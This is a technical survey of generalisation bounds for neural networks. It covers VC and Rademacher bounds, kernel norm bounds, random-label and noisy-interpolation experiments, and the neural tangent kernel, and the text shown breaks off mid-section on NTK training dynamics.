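# Generalisation bounds for neural networks from Rademacher complexity, kernels and PAC-Bayes, and their limits

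## What a generalisation bound says

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Such theorems are part of statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded around 1970 by working out when a model's error on a sample is a good guide to its error on other data. Neural networks, which are functions built from layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps, are hard for this theory to explain. They usually have more adjustable weights than training examples and often fit those examples perfectly, yet they still do well on new ones. Researchers have tried to explain this with several tools, chiefly Rademacher complexity (how well a class of functions can fit random noise), kernels (similarity functions that let learning be treated geometrically) and PAC-Bayes (how far training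 moves a probability distribution over the weights).

### Two risks and the gap between them

Suppose that an unknown distribution generates pairs (x, y), for instance a photograph and its label, and that a learner receives n of them as a training set S. A loss ℓ scores each prediction. The population risk of a model f is its expected loss on a fresh pair, and the empirical risk is its average loss on the training set:

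R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The generalisation gap is R(f) − R̂(f). If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, both risks are error rates, so a network with no training errors and 14% errors on new images has a gap of 14 percentage points. We cannot compute R(f) directly because the data distribution is unknown. A generalisation bound gives an upper limit on R(f) in terms of quantities we can compute, and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the training set.

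The standard theorems assume that the training examples and new data are drawn independently from the same distribution. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a philosophical study of the field, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) consider this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, though not the one in dispute. The theorems give no guarantee when a model trained on scans from one hospital is used at another. The loss must also be bounded, usually between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, is unbounded, so the theorems usually concern the error rate or a bounded substitute for it. Whoever applies the theorem must fix the class of functions (in PAC-Bayes, the prior distribution over weights) before seeing the data.

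### Why a trained model needs more than Hoeffding's inequality

Take a single function f and fix it before drawing any data. Its n losses are then independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean R(f), and Hoeffding's inequality, a classical result on averages of such numbers, gives with probability at least 1 − δ

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.0068, or about 0.7 of a percentage point. This bound is very tight, but it doesn't apply to a trained network, because training uses S to choose f.

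Suppose a learner stores the training labels in a table and gives the wrong answer on every other input. If inputs never repeat, its empirical risk is 0 and its population risk is 1, whatever the training set. Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each such table separately. Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), explains the problem using the set of "bad" samples for a function f, those on which f's training error is misleading. Hoeffding's inequality implies that this set is improbable for each f, but it doesn't identify the samples in it. So every sample could be bad for the function that training produces from it.

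Uniform convergence repairs this by moving "for every f" inside the probability. For a class F of functions,

P( for every f in F: R(f) − R̂(f) ≤ ε(n, δ) ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The samples on which the bound fails for at least one member of F now have total probability at most δ. On any other sample, the bound holds for whichever member of F the training procedure returns, regardless of how it was chosen.

The simplest way to get such a guarantee is to take a finite class of functions F, apply Hoeffding's inequality to each function and add up the failure probabilities. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the gap is then at most √((ln(2|F|) + ln(1/δ))/2n) for all functions at once. With the same n and δ as before, the bound for a million functions is 1.4 percentage points. A neural network with 1,649,402 weights, each stored in 32 bits, can have up to 2 to the power 52.8 million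 settings, and the bound is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points. This bound is true but vacuous, meaning that it is no better than the trivial bound, here that an error rate can't exceed 100%.

One can instead count the different labellings that the class can produce on a sample, since many weight settings produce the same one. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of two-way classifiers is the largest k for which some k inputs can receive all 2ᵏ labellings from functions in the class. A class with VC dimension k produces at most (en/k)ᵏ labellings of n > k inputs, and its gap is at most of order √(k ln(n/k)/n). The VC dimension can be very different from the number of parameters. Zhao's example, the family sign(sin(ax)), has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. For networks with sign activations and p weights, however, the best upper bound on the VC dimension is of order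 p log p, so the guarantee is informative only when there are more examples than weights, which is not the case for most modern networks.

Finite VC dimension is necessary as well as sufficient for a guarantee that covers every possible distribution, so a better proof cannot remove the limits of the VC approach. The remaining option is to give up some of that generality and let the bound depend on the data.

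### Rademacher complexity

Let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class G on a sample z₁, …, zₙ is

Rad(G) = E over σ of [ sup over g in G of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(zᵢ) ].

If we label each of the n sample points +1 or −1 by a coin flip, the empirical Rademacher complexity of a function class is the highest correlation any function in the class achieves with the labels, averaged over the flips. A class with a single function has complexity 0. The class containing only the constant functions +1 and −1 has complexity of about 0.8/√n, which is 0.0036 at n = 50,000. A class of ±1-valued functions that can match every sign pattern on the sample has complexity 1, the maximum.

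Now let G contain the losses of the models, that is, the functions (x, y) ↦ ℓ(f(x), y) for f in F, with values between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2 Rad(G) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the main steps of the proof. Φ(S) denotes the largest gap in the class. Replacing one training example changes every empirical risk by at most 1/n, so it changes Φ by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to functions with bounded changes of this kind, then shows that Φ is close to its mean with high probability.

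The bound on the mean of Φ uses a second "ghost" sample of n fresh examples. The population risk is the expected empirical risk on the ghost sample, so the mean of Φ is at most the expected largest difference between the two samples' empirical risks. The i-th real example and the i-th ghost example have the same distribution, so swapping them flips the sign of the i-th difference but leaves the expectation unchanged. Random signs σᵢ can therefore be inserted without changing the expectation, a step called symmetrisation. Splitting the sum into its real and ghost halves then bounds the mean by twice the Rademacher complexity, averaged over samples. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality replaces that average with the complexity of the observed sample, which accounts for the factor 3 and for the 2 inside the logarithm.

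With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.022, so whether the bound is useful depends mainly on Rad(G). The requirement to fix the class in advance can be relaxed. One can fix a hundred nested classes, say networks with weight norm up to 1, 2, and so on to 100, give each a failure probability of δ/100, and afterwards use the smallest class that contains the trained network. This raises the last term from 0.022 to 0.030. Vapnik's structural risk minimisation is based on this method.

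### From margins to error rates

Rad(G) is the complexity of the losses, but we can usually calculate only Rad(F), the complexity of the raw scores. Talagrand's contraction lemma relates the two. If a function φ changes by at most Λ times any change in its input, then applying φ to every score multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most Λ. The zero-one error jumps, so no finite Λ works for it.

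The way round is to use the margin, the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the best wrong one. With two classes labelled +1 and −1 and a single score f(x), this is usually taken as y·f(x). The ramp loss at level γ is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls in a straight line as the margin grows, and is 0 from γ upwards. It never lies below the zero-one error and its slope is 1/γ, so the standard theorem and the contraction lemma give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

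P(y·f(x) ≤ 0) ≤ (average ramp loss on S) + (2/γ) Rad(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

A larger margin threshold γ shrinks the complexity term but counts more training points as partly wrong. Scaling up the network to allow a larger γ doesn't improve the bound. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies every margin by ten, but the class needed to contain the rescaled network is also ten times as complex. Nagarajan points out that if a margin bound ignored the size of the weights, rescaling alone would be enough to "prove" perfect generalisation.

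### Kernels and the spaces they generate

Rad(F) is easiest to control when F is a ball in a space of functions with a well-behaved inner product, and kernels provide such spaces. A kernel k(x, x′) is a symmetric measure of similarity such that, for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the kernel matrix K with entries k(xᵢ, xⱼ) satisfies vᵀKv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Equivalently, there is a feature map φ into a Hilbert space (a complete vector space with an inner product, possibly of infinite dimension) such that k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩. The linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′ on real numbers has the feature map φ(x) = x. Every feature map for the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) is infinite-dimensional.

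Every kernel generates its own reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Start from the functions k(·, x), one for each input x, define their inner products by ⟨k(·, x), k(·, x′)⟩ = k(x, x′), and take all weighted sums and their limits. Evaluating a function is then an inner product, f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩, and this is the reproducing property. For f = Σᵢ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ) the squared RKHS norm is ‖f‖² = αᵀKα. The reproducing property also yields

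|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)),

so a function with a small norm can't change much between inputs that are similar under the kernel.

The Gaussian kernel at the points 0, 1 and 2 gives a matrix K with rows (1, 0.61, 0.14), (0.61, 1, 0.61) and (0.14, 0.61, 1). This matrix is invertible, so some function in the RKHS fits any three labels exactly, and the smallest squared norm of such a function is yᵀK⁻¹y. This is 1.8 for the labels (1, 1, 1) and 13.9 for (1, −1, 1), so the rougher labelling needs a function with a larger norm. The linear kernel can't fit either labelling, since its RKHS contains only straight lines through the origin.

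### The random-label experiment

The experiment that set the terms for most later work came from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and trained standard networks on it twice: once with the true labels, and once after replacing every label with a random one. They changed neither the architecture nor the learning-rate schedule. These are their accuracies without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights):

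| Network | Weights | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Every network learned the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the labels, training accuracy stayed perfect while test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. Weight decay mostly did not prevent memorisation, though AlexNet with weight decay did not converge on random labels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception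 network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels.

They also proved that a two-layer network with ReLU activations (which replace negative values by zero) and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, puts the threshold of one hidden neuron just below each projected point, and solves a triangular system for the output weights. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, this takes 102,352 weights, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception has.

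A bound on the gap that depends only on the architecture, the inputs, n and δ has the same value for the true labels as for the random ones. The small Inception's gap on random labels was about 0.90, so a valid bound must be at least that large on the true labels too, where the gap was 0.14. Bounds based on the number of parameters, the number of labellings or the Rademacher complexity of all the functions the architecture can express are therefore too loose to be useful here. In the last case, the complexity is close to its maximum, and the bound on the gap is about 1.

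As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, gradient descent also fits random labels, so the class of functions it reaches isn't simple, at least if one defines that class without reference to the labels. This holds even if the class is only a small part of what the architecture can express. The argument doesn't apply to bounds that use the margins or weight norms of the trained network, because these quantities can differ between training on true labels and training on random ones.

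Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, exactly with a kernel method and got 1.2% test error from a solution with a norm of about 220. When they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the error halved but the norm rose to 390. The comparison isn't quite fair because the two norms belong to different kernels, but it suggests that a norm alone is not a reliable guide to test error.

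Label noise also limits bounds on the gap. If even the best possible classifier errs at rate q, a model that interpolates, meaning that it fits every training label exactly, has empirical risk 0 and population risk at least q. Its gap is therefore at least q however large n becomes. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that bounds on the gap are vacuous in this setting. That seems too strong, since a bound of 0.08 would be very informative when q = 0.05, but no bound on the gap can shrink to zero here.

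Belkin and colleagues found in 2018 that kernel machines also generalise after fitting noisy data exactly. In 2019 they described "double descent", in which test error falls again once a model grows past the size at which it can first fit its training data exactly. As of July 2026, Bandeira and colleagues still listed when and why such oversized networks generalise as one of the central open questions.

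### Four tests for a bound

A model's population error is always easy to bound using labelled examples held back from training. With 10,000 of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives the error to within about 1.5 points at δ = 0.01, because the model does not depend on these examples. Nagarajan objects that this explains nothing, since it amounts to saying that the model does well on unseen data because it does well on unseen data. A bound computed from the training data is supposed to offer more, and four questions help to judge whether it does.

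1. Is it below 1? An error bound of 19 may still have the right shape, but it certifies nothing.
2. Does it shrink as n grows? The real gap does on natural data, and a bound that moves the other way is tracking something else.
3. Does it separate true labels from random ones? It should be small for the first run in the table above, and it has to be large for the second.
4. Does it apply to the network that someone actually trained? Some theorems cover only a compressed copy, a version with random noise in its weights, or an idealised network of enormous width.

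## The basic kernel bound

A margin bound needs a value for Rad(F), and when F is a ball in an RKHS a few lines of algebra supply it. Let F contain every function with RKHS norm at most B. The reproducing property turns each value f(xᵢ) into the inner product ⟨f, k(·, xᵢ)⟩, so the correlation between f and the random signs is also an inner product:

(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) = (1/n) ⟨f, v⟩, where v = Σᵢ σᵢ k(·, xᵢ).

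By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality ⟨f, v⟩ is at most ‖f‖·‖v‖, and the function in the ball that points along v attains this maximum. The largest correlation in the class is therefore exactly B‖v‖/n, which leaves only the average length of v to calculate. Jensen's inequality bounds that average by the square root of the average squared length. The squared length is easy, because σᵢσⱼ averages to 0 when i ≠ j and always equals 1 when i = j:

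E‖v‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ E[σᵢσⱼ] k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = Σᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ) = trace K.

Hence

Rad(F) ≤ B √(trace K) / n.

For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, such as the Gaussian, the trace is n and the complexity is at most B/√n.

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, proved this bound and combined it with the ramp loss. A version with smaller constants comes from Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, a paper on training small networks to copy larger ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f with norm at most B satisfies

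P(y·f(x) ≤ 0) ≤ (average ramp loss on S) + (2B/γn) √(trace K) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

At n = 10,000, γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.041, compared with 0.133 for the corresponding term in the 2002 theorem.

Jensen's inequality is the only lossy step in the calculation of Rad(F). *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) gives a lower bound of B√(trace K/2)/n, so the trace bound is at most 41% too large. A much better guarantee therefore has to come from a smaller class or a different argument.

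### Why the number of features never appears

The proof uses the feature map only through inner products. We can picture v as the end of an n-step walk through feature space, where a coin flip decides whether to take each step forwards or backwards. If each step has length 1, the root-mean-square distance from the start is √n in any number of dimensions, even infinitely many.

Linear classifiers on D features have VC dimension D, so a VC bound is vacuous for the Gaussian kernel, whose feature space is infinite-dimensional. By contrast, the trace bound gives a complexity of 0.01 for the same kernel when B = 1 and n = 10,000. Extra features make it possible to fit more labellings, but this affects the trace bound only through B, the norm that the fit requires.

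### The norm that the labels require

The three-point example with the Gaussian kernel used yᵀK⁻¹y as the smallest squared norm that fits the labels y exactly. To derive this formula, split any function f into a part in the span of k(·, x₁), …, k(·, xₙ) and a part orthogonal to that span. The orthogonal part has inner product zero with every k(·, xᵢ), so by the reproducing property it is zero at every training input. It adds to the norm without helping the fit, and the smallest interpolating function must do without it. That function is therefore f = Σᵢ αᵢ k(·, xᵢ). Its values on the training inputs are Kα, so α = K⁻¹y if K is invertible, and

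‖f‖² = αᵀKα = yᵀK⁻¹y.

Harutyunyan and colleagues call this number the supervision complexity of the labels. It also limits the norm of kernel machines that don't interpolate. Suppose a learner minimises the average loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖f‖², where the loss is never negative and is zero for a perfect prediction. The interpolating function has zero loss, so the minimiser's norm can't be larger than that function's norm.

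If K has eigenvectors uⱼ with eigenvalues κⱼ, then yᵀK⁻¹y = Σⱼ (uⱼᵀy)²/κⱼ. A component of the labels along uⱼ therefore adds little to the sum when κⱼ is large and a lot when κⱼ is tiny.

The theorem requires B to be fixed before the labels are seen, so we cannot set B = √(yᵀK⁻¹y) directly. Instead, we again fix nested classes in advance and split δ among them, which is called a union bound. Harutyunyan and colleagues use one ball for every whole number B from 1 to about γ√n/2 (for k(x, x) = 1), since larger values make the complexity term exceed 1. They then take the smallest whole number at or above √(yᵀK⁻¹y).

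With n = 10,000, k(x, x) = 1, labels ±1 and γ = 1, the interpolating function has a margin of exactly 1 on every training example, so its average ramp loss is 0. If y lies along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue 1,000, a tenth of the trace, then yᵀK⁻¹y = ‖y‖²/1,000 = 10 and B = √10 ≈ 3.16. The complexity term is 2 × 3.16 × 100/10,000 ≈ 0.06, and adding the confidence term at δ = 0.05 gives a bound of about 0.10. This bound is valid if B = 3.16 was fixed in advance. With the union bound over 50 values of B, B rounds up to 4 and the bound rises to 0.14, which is still useful.

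Now let K be the identity matrix, so that the kernel is 0 between any two different training inputs. Then yᵀK⁻¹y is 10,000, B is 100, and the complexity term is 2, which makes the bound vacuous. A vacuous bound is appropriate here because, if the kernel is also 0 between new inputs and the training inputs, the interpolating function is 0 on every new input and doesn't predict its label.

If the labels are independent random signs, the average of yᵀK⁻¹y is trace(K⁻¹). By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is at least n²/trace K for every kernel, which is n when k(x, x) = 1. The bound therefore passes one test from the random-label experiment, since it can be small for real labels and is vacuous for random ones. However, it is sensitive to small components of y along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. If 99% of ‖y‖² in the example lay along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1,000 and the other 1% along one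 with eigenvalue 0.01, yᵀK⁻¹y would rise from 10 to about 10,010.

### Faster rates from decaying eigenvalues

The trace bound shrinks like 1/√n when B is fixed. It covers every function in the ball, including those that fit the data badly and that no sensible learner would return. A local Rademacher complexity covers only the functions close to the best one in the class.

The relevant eigenvalues are those of the kernel's integral operator, which averages k(x, ·)f(·) over the input distribution. Call them μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …; the eigenvalues of K/n are estimates of them. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, consider the functions in the unit ball whose mean square is at most ρ and bound their complexity by

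√((2/n) Σⱼ min(ρ, μⱼ)).

A lower bound of the same form holds up to a constant. For large ρ this is the trace bound again, apart from a factor of √2. For small ρ, the cap limits what each leading direction can contribute, and the rest contribute only their own small eigenvalues. For a learner that minimises the empirical risk over the ball, the excess risk (its population risk minus that of the best function in the ball) is then at most of order

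min over h of [ h/n + √((1/n) Σ over j > h of μ̂ⱼ) ],

where μ̂ⱼ are the eigenvalues of K/n. The learner pays for h directions as if it were fitting h parameters, and pays the trace price for the remainder. If μ̂ⱼ = 2⁻ʲ and n = 10,000, h = 0 gives 0.01 and h = 10 gives 0.0013. Exponential decay in general gives a rate of order (log n)/n.

These fast rates come with very large constants. For squared loss between 0 and 1, the explicit constants in *Local Rademacher Complexities* give a bound above 38 at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, which is vacuous. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson don't think their constants are optimal. The result also needs a loss with enough curvature that any function with nearly optimal risk is close to the optimal function. Squared loss on a bounded convex class meets this condition, but zero-one error generally does not.

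The effective dimension N(λ) = Σⱼ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ) expresses the same idea for kernel ridge regression, which minimises the average squared error plus λ‖f‖². It is a soft count of the eigenvalues larger than λ. If the target function f* lies in the RKHS, the penalty adds an error of order λ‖f*‖², and label noise adds an error of order N(λ)/n. If μⱼ = j^(−β), then N(λ) is of order λ^(−1/β). The two errors balance at λ = n^(−β/(β+1)), and the squared error falls at the same rate. With β = 2 and n = 10,000, λ is 0.0022 and N(λ) is about 33, so the infinite-dimensional class behaves like one with a few dozen parameters.

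No method can improve on this rate in the worst case over such targets. *Fixing an error in Caponnetto and de Vito (2007)* (Sutherland, 2017) corrects a mistake in how the standard proof bounds the effective dimension and shows that the main theorem still holds.

The rate depends on two assumptions, both stated in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025). The capacity condition fixes how fast the eigenvalues decay. The source condition fixes how smooth the target is relative to the kernel, and its base case, as in *Infinite-Dimensional Spherical Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026), is that the target lies in the RKHS. Smoother targets allow faster rates. Theorists usually treat the exponents in these conditions as free parameters, according to *Learning between the peaks* (2026), which instead derives them from the covariance of the inputs.

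A user with a real dataset can estimate the eigenvalues from K but can't verify the source condition, because it concerns the unknown target. If the target is far from everything in the ball, the learner converges quickly to a poor predictor. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) makes the general point that a small class protects against overfitting but not underfitting.

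### How smooth the target must be

Belonging to an RKHS is a demanding condition in high dimensions. Sobolev spaces are the standard way to measure smoothness. The space of order s contains the functions whose derivatives up to order s are square-integrable, and the definition extends to fractional s. On a bounded region of d-dimensional space there are about Mᵈ independent waves with frequency up to M, so the j-th wave in order of frequency has a frequency of about j^(1/d). A Sobolev kernel of order s gives a wave of frequency M an eigenvalue of about M^(−2s), so μⱼ is about j^(−2s/d).

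Favero (2025) explains in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* that the eigenvalues of a kernel with bounded k(x, x) have a finite sum, so they must decay faster than 1/j. The exponent 2s/d must therefore exceed 1, that is, s > d/2. Comparing the rates for smooth functions and for RKHS balls in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) gives the same condition.

MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the condition requires more than 392 derivatives. The RKHS of the Laplacian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), usually described as non-smooth, is a Sobolev space of order (d + 1)/2, or 392.5 for MNIST. The Gaussian kernel requires more smoothness than any finite order. The function max(0, x₁), which has a crease along a flat surface, belongs only to Sobolev spaces of order below 1.5, in any dimension. A class label that jumps from −1 to +1 across such a surface belongs only to those of order below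 0.5. So if the two classes touch, the true labelling is not in the RKHS, and the norm needed to fit it increases without limit as the sample grows, even when every label is correct. A gap between the classes avoids this, since a smooth function can change sign inside the gap.

*Learning between the peaks* cites results in which, if the data lie on a surface of lower dimension, the surface's dimension replaces d. For images on a 20-dimensional surface, the requirement would be more than 10 derivatives, which is much milder than 392 but still restrictive.

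### Kernel machines that fit noise

The first serious experimental difficulty for the bound arises within kernel learning itself. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, trained kernel machines on six real datasets of images, speech and text, and on two synthetic ones. They fitted the training data both by running an accelerated form of stochastic gradient descent until the training classification error reached zero, and by solving Kα = y directly, which gives the interpolating function of smallest norm.

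Interpolating the original labels did little harm. On the full MNIST training set with the Gaussian kernel, the direct solution had a test error of 1.24%, compared with 1.21% for gradient descent stopped at the best time. With the Laplacian kernel, both errors were 1.57%. On the other datasets, early stopping gave at most a modest improvement.

Good results on clean data don't contradict the theory, since the labels might be nearly a smooth function of the inputs. Belkin and colleagues therefore replaced a fraction of the labels with random ones. If 10% of the labels in a ten-class problem are replaced, even a perfect classifier gets 9% of the noisy test labels wrong. The table shows test errors on MNIST for interpolating kernel machines, with the nearest-neighbour rule (copy the label of the closest training image) for comparison.

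| Training images | Gaussian, no added noise | Gaussian, 10% noise | Laplacian, 10% noise | Nearest neighbour, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.35% | 20.98% | 21.08% | 28.90% |
| 3,000 | 4.10% | 14.00% | 13.85% | 22.78% |
| 15,000 | 2.07% | 12.16% | 11.41% | 21.21% |

The kernel machines fit every wrong training label and still came within about three percentage points of the best possible error at 15,000 images. Even with 80% of the labels corrupted, they performed well above chance. On MNIST with that much corruption, a perfect classifier errs on 72% of the labels and a random guess on 90%, so an informative bound would have to fall between those two values.

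The norms behaved differently from the errors. One synthetic dataset had 50 dimensions and two classes that a single coordinate separates almost perfectly. Adding 1% label noise to it multiplied the norm by more than ten, while the test error rose only to about 1%. On MNIST, 1% noise also increased the norm sharply. On TIMIT, a speech dataset whose labels are already ambiguous, even 10% noise barely changed it. The norms also grew quickly with n, so a bound proportional to the norm can get worse with more data while the actual error falls.

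When labels are noisy, the complexity term in the basic bound doesn't shrink as n grows. If noise flips each ±1 label independently with probability q, each label has variance 4q(1 − q). Every diagonal entry of K⁻¹ is at least 1 when k(x, x) = 1, so the average of yᵀK⁻¹y over the flips is at least 4q(1 − q)n. Substituting this value into the bound at γ = 1 gives a complexity term of 4√(q(1 − q)), whatever n is. This term is 0.87 for q = 5% and passes 1 at q = 6.7%. These values are the best case over all kernels with k(x, x) = 1. For a smooth kernel, K has many tiny eigenvalues, so the entries of K⁻¹ are huge and the bound is far worse.

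Belkin and colleagues proved a stronger asymptotic result for the Gaussian kernel and similar smooth kernels. If the labels are noisy, then with high probability any function that fits all of them with a fixed margin has norm greater than A·exp(c·n^(1/d)), for some positive constants A and c. The proof uses the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the VC dimension that counts only labellings achieved with a given margin. For a ball of radius R, this dimension grows no faster than (log R)ᵈ. When a function has no training loss on noisy data, the gap between its training and test loss does not shrink as n grows. The dimension of the ball containing it must therefore be at least proportional to n, and solving for R gives the bound.

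Most kernel bounds scale as a power of the norm divided by a power of n, so they eventually diverge, though perhaps only at very large n. If c were 1, the exponential in 50 dimensions would not overtake even √n until about n = 10¹⁰⁴. For datasets of ordinary size, the measured norms and the calculation above are better evidence than the theorem.

The experiments show that the norm of the fitted function can't explain why these interpolating machines predict well on noisy data. Some bounds grow only with the logarithm of the norm, but Belkin and colleagues note that they all require a non-zero error tolerance and so don't cover exact interpolation. Depth can't explain it either, because a kernel machine is in effect a two-layer network with a fixed first layer. The ease of fitting noise can't explain it, because the Laplacian and Gaussian kernels had similar test errors but differed greatly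 in how easily they fit noise. The Laplacian kernel took 7 passes through the data to fit random MNIST labels and 4 to fit the true ones, while the Gaussian kernel took 873 and 20.

Norm bounds remain sound for machines that regularise enough to keep B moderate, and for targets that lie in the RKHS. Explaining the experiments required an argument that doesn't rely on bounding the gap between training and test error. The only precedent Belkin and colleagues could cite was the nearest-neighbour rule, which has no training error and, with unlimited data, has an error at most twice the best possible. Later work on benign overfitting found conditions under which interpolating noise is harmless, but these are not the usual conditions in deep learning. Harutyunyan (2023) reports in *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* that memorising wrong labels in deep learning significantly degrades test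 performance.

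## Very wide networks as kernel machines

The kernel bound would cover a neural network if training the network amounted to fitting a function in some RKHS, which is nearly true for very wide networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) identified the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, and within a year several groups had used it to bound the error of networks with far more weights than training examples. These bounds don't grow with the width, and some can be computed before training, but they require wider networks than anyone has ever used.

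### Linearising a network around its initial weights

Let f(w, x) be the output of a network with weights w, and let w₀ be its random initial weights. As long as w stays close to w₀, a first-order Taylor expansion describes the network well:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ⟨∇f(w₀, x), w − w₀⟩,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is a complicated function of x but a linear function of w. It is a linear model with one feature per weight, namely the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. Its kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

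Θ(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(w₀, x), ∇f(w₀, x′)⟩.

When a small training step on x′ changes the output there, Θ(x, x′) determines how much the same step changes the output at x.

The kernel also describes training. Take the squared loss ½ Σᵢ (f(w, xᵢ) − yᵢ)² and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If ŷ is the vector of outputs on the training inputs, the chain rule gives

dŷ/dt = −K(t)(ŷ − y),

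where K(t) is the kernel matrix computed from the gradients at the current weights. This equation is exact at any width, but K(t) changes as the weights move. If K(t) were constant, the equation would describe kernel regression, and training from zero output would lead to the interpolating function with the smallest RKHS norm.

Jacot and colleagues proved that K(t) becomes constant in the limit of infinite width. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) states the result for fully connected networks: as the widths of all hidden layers go to infinity, the kernel converges to a limit that depends only on the depth, and it stays at that limit up to any fixed training time.

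### Why width freezes the kernel

A two-layer ReLU network shows the reason. Let

f(x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x),

where the output weights aᵣ are +1 or −1 and stay fixed, so that training changes only the input weights wᵣ of the m hidden neurons. The gradient with respect to wᵣ is aᵣx/√m if neuron r is active on x, meaning that wᵣ·x ≥ 0, and zero otherwise. The kernel value for two inputs is therefore their inner product times the fraction of neurons that are active on both.

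At initialisation this fraction is an average of m independent random draws, so by Hoeffding's inequality it is within about 1/√m of its expected value. Training can change it only by switching neurons on or off. The total distance the weights must move to fit n labels doesn't grow with m, so each neuron moves a distance of order 1/√m. A neuron can turn on or off for a given input only if wᵣ·x started within that distance of zero, which also has probability of order 1/√m.

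Suppose the weights move a total Euclidean distance of 10, spread equally over a million neurons, so each neuron's weights move 0.01. If the initial weights have standard deviation 1 and the inputs have length 1, fewer than 1% of the neurons can switch between active and inactive on any given input. In this situation, called the lazy regime, the many small movements together change the output enough to fit the labels, while the kernel hardly changes.

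*On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for a family of regularised losses, the same limit holds for deep, convolutional and residual networks with smooth layers. The bound on the difference between the network's outputs and those of its kernel machine shrinks like (ln m)/√m, but its constant contains the exponential of the norm of the kernel matrix, and that norm typically grows in proportion to n.

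### Training speed and the labels

The best-known generalisation bound based on the NTK comes from Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*. They study the two-layer network above with Gaussian initial weights of small standard deviation τ and random signs aᵣ, and train it by full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss. For inputs of length 1, the infinite-width kernel matrix has a closed form:

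H∞ᵢⱼ = xᵢ·xⱼ (π − θᵢⱼ)/2π,

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between xᵢ and xⱼ. The factor (π − θᵢⱼ)/2π is the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. Every diagonal entry is ½. Two inputs at 60° give 1/6, and orthogonal inputs give 0.

Because τ is tiny, the outputs start close to zero. If η is the learning rate, each step changes the outputs by about −ηH∞(ŷ − y), so after k steps the error y − ŷ is about (I − ηH∞)ᵏy. Let uⱼ be the eigenvectors of H∞ and κⱼ the eigenvalues. Arora and colleagues prove that, at sufficient width,

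‖y − ŷ(k)‖ = √(Σⱼ (1 − ηκⱼ)²ᵏ (uⱼᵀy)²) ± ε

for every k at once. The part of the labels along uⱼ thus shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηκⱼ at each step. With η = 0.001, a component with eigenvalue 100 falls to a tenth of its size in 22 steps, and a component with eigenvalue 0.1 takes about 23,000.

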